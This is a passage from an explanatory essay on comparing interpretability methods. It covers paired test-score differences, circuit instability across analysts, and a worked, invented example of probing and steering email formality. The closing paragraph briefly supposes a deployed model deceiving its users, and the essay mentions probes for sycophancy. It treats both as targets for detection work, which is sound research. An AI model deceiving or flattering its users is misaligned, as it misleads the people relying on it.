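A researcher choosing between two methods can do better by looking at the difference between their scores on the same test items. Hard items tend to lower both scores, so the difference usually varies less than either score does. Besides their 10% margin, Sadeghi and Becker required the 95% interval for this difference to exclude zero. The interval requirement makes it less likely that a lucky result is taken for a real gain, and the margin rules out real gains too small to matter. The margin should be the smallest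 improvement that would justify the extra data, tuning and computing time. If the interval includes both zero and gains above the margin, the comparison is unresolved. The simpler method is a sensible choice for now, but the researcher has not shown that the two methods perform equally well.

### Check how much depends on the analyst

Two careful researchers can reach different answers with the same model and the same tool. The best measurements of this come from work on circuits, the sets of connections inside a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits in three small language models and compared them using the Jaccard index. This is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections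 that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

When Méloux and colleagues resampled the data, the average index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Changing the analysis settings could lower the index much further. In one task, two versions of the same method found circuits with an index of only 0.086, though both reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. In another task, the lowest index was 0.071. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting such figures routinely and suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

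*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines how this instability affects written explanations. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how the systems work, and an explanation is of little use for this if a second analyst would write an incompatible one. Mahale varied seven kinds of choice, using only options from published software, and fixed the analysis in advance. The choices gave 15,840 combinations for one task in GPT-2 small. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement.

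Just under half of the combinations, 7,561, produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these combinations disagreed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Requiring the same evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only which part of the model they were in, 27.1% of pairs disagreed.

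The circuits were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, so they were not meaningless. The study also covers only one small model and one task. The difference of means may give more stable results, because a direction is simpler than a circuit and the method involves fewer choices than a circuit search. Even so, with 32 layers, three ways of combining tokens and 13 penalties, a researcher can compute 1,248 directions from one dataset before choosing a steering strength.

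Even a trivial choice can affect a probe's result. In one of Kirin's tests, adding activations to a baseline raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.053. The 95% interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders, depending on how the software broke ties when it assigned questions to folds.

Before comparing methods, a researcher can list the defensible settings, such as which layer to use and how to combine tokens, then repeat the comparison with each and report how often the winner changes. If a general method wins only with some of these settings, its advantage may come from them.

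### An invented case

Suppose a company wants to monitor and adjust how formally its AI model writes emails. The numbers here are invented. A researcher has 300 pairs of emails, ten on each of 30 topics. Each pair contains a formal and an informal version of the same message. The model has 4,096 dimensions. It tends to end formal emails with "Sincerely" and informal ones with "Cheers".

The researcher compares the difference of means, a discriminant direction with a tuned λ, and a direction from distributed alignment search (DAS), trained so that an interchange changes the closing word. In each of five rounds, the researcher holds out six topics for testing, fits the methods on 18 others and chooses settings on the remaining six, so that every topic is used for testing once. The researcher chooses the general method only if it does better by at least 0.02 AUROC for detection or 5 percentage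 points for steering, and the interval for the difference excludes zero.

The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. Steering gains are increases in the share of emails that readers judge formal. The side effect is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence on unrelated text.

| Measurement | Difference of means | Tuned discriminant | DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, training topics | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
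| AUROC, held-out topics | 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) |
| Interchange effect, training topics, as a multiple of copying the whole activation | 0.94 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| The same, held-out topics | 0.92 (0.84 to 1.00) | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.38) | 2.4 (2.1 to 2.7) |
| Side effect of a push of fixed length | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| Steering gain from that push, in points | 31 | 11 | 54 |
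| Steering gain at a side effect of 0.020, in points | 31 (24 to 38) | 13 (7 to 19) | 34 (26 to 42) |
| Fall in formal closings after ablation, in points | 18 (12 to 24) | 4 (−1 to 9) | 7 (2 to 12) |

If the company wants to monitor drafts like these, it should use the discriminant. Its AUROC on held-out topics is 0.07 higher (interval 0.05 to 0.09) than that of the difference of means.

For steering, DAS leads the difference of means by 3 points when both disturb unrelated text equally, with an interval of −3 to 9. This misses the margin, so the company should steer with the difference of means. When every push has the same length, DAS gains 54 points against 31, but it also disturbs unrelated text more than twice as much. A random direction that causes the same disturbance gains 2 points, so most of the 31 points don't come from disturbance alone.

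The difference of means is also the better choice for someone who wants to know what the model itself does at this layer. Interchanging it reproduces 92% of the effect of copying the whole activation. The DAS direction has 2.4 times that effect, and the excess probably comes from its training. We learn little from the small fall after ablating the discriminant, because a refitted probe still has an AUROC of 0.94.

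The choice of method for monitoring could change again if the text changes. Suppose the company wants to monitor emails from its customers, and the researcher labels 200 of them. On these emails, the discriminant scores 0.84 and the difference of means scores 0.83, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.04 for the gap between the scores. The discriminant's advantage was partly specific to the prepared pairs, and the difference of means, which is simpler, is the better choice for this use until more labelled emails are available.

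### Two objections

One objection is that preferring simple methods can reinforce a mistaken view of a concept. If researchers assume every concept is a single direction, they may collect only two-sided contrasts, test only single directions and never notice that a model arranges the days of the week in a circle.

The margin protects against this only partly. A flexible method will win if it captures something that matters in the tests, but the tests may reflect the researchers' assumptions. Researchers can reduce the risk by also running a flexible probe, purely as a diagnostic, on data with more than two values of the concept. If the probe does clearly better, the simple picture is incomplete. Researchers should also question choices that seem neutral. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, averaging over all the tokens, which seemed a simple default, hid much of the signal for sycophancy.

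The objection still partly holds, because with little data, a real but modest departure from a single direction will usually fall short of the margin. A researcher should then say that there are too few data to tell, and repeat the comparison when there are more.

Another objection is that held-out data predict future performance less well each time someone consults them to make a choice, as *Model Selection Best Practices* explains. Suppose 20 methods are equally good and each test score has an independent error of 0.015. The best score will then be about 0.028 too high on average, enough to exceed a margin of 0.02 by luck. In practice the methods share test items and make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. But people may have used a public dataset to make hundreds of choices without counting them.

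Researchers can slow this down by keeping one test set sealed until the final comparison and recording every use of the others. New data are better still. Kirin found that adding activations to the model's confidence raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.243, but then suspected that the probe was partly recognising hard questions. Checking this on the same data would have meant designing the test after seeing the result, so he generated 1,164 new questions and fixed the analysis beforehand. On the new questions, the gain was 0.153 over the original baseline and 0.053 over a baseline that included features of the question.

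A program could easily write and mark new questions. But for rare behaviours, such as a deployed model deceiving its users, there may be only a few dozen real examples. It then makes sense to develop the methods on artificial examples and save the real ones for a single comparison of the best two or three methods.
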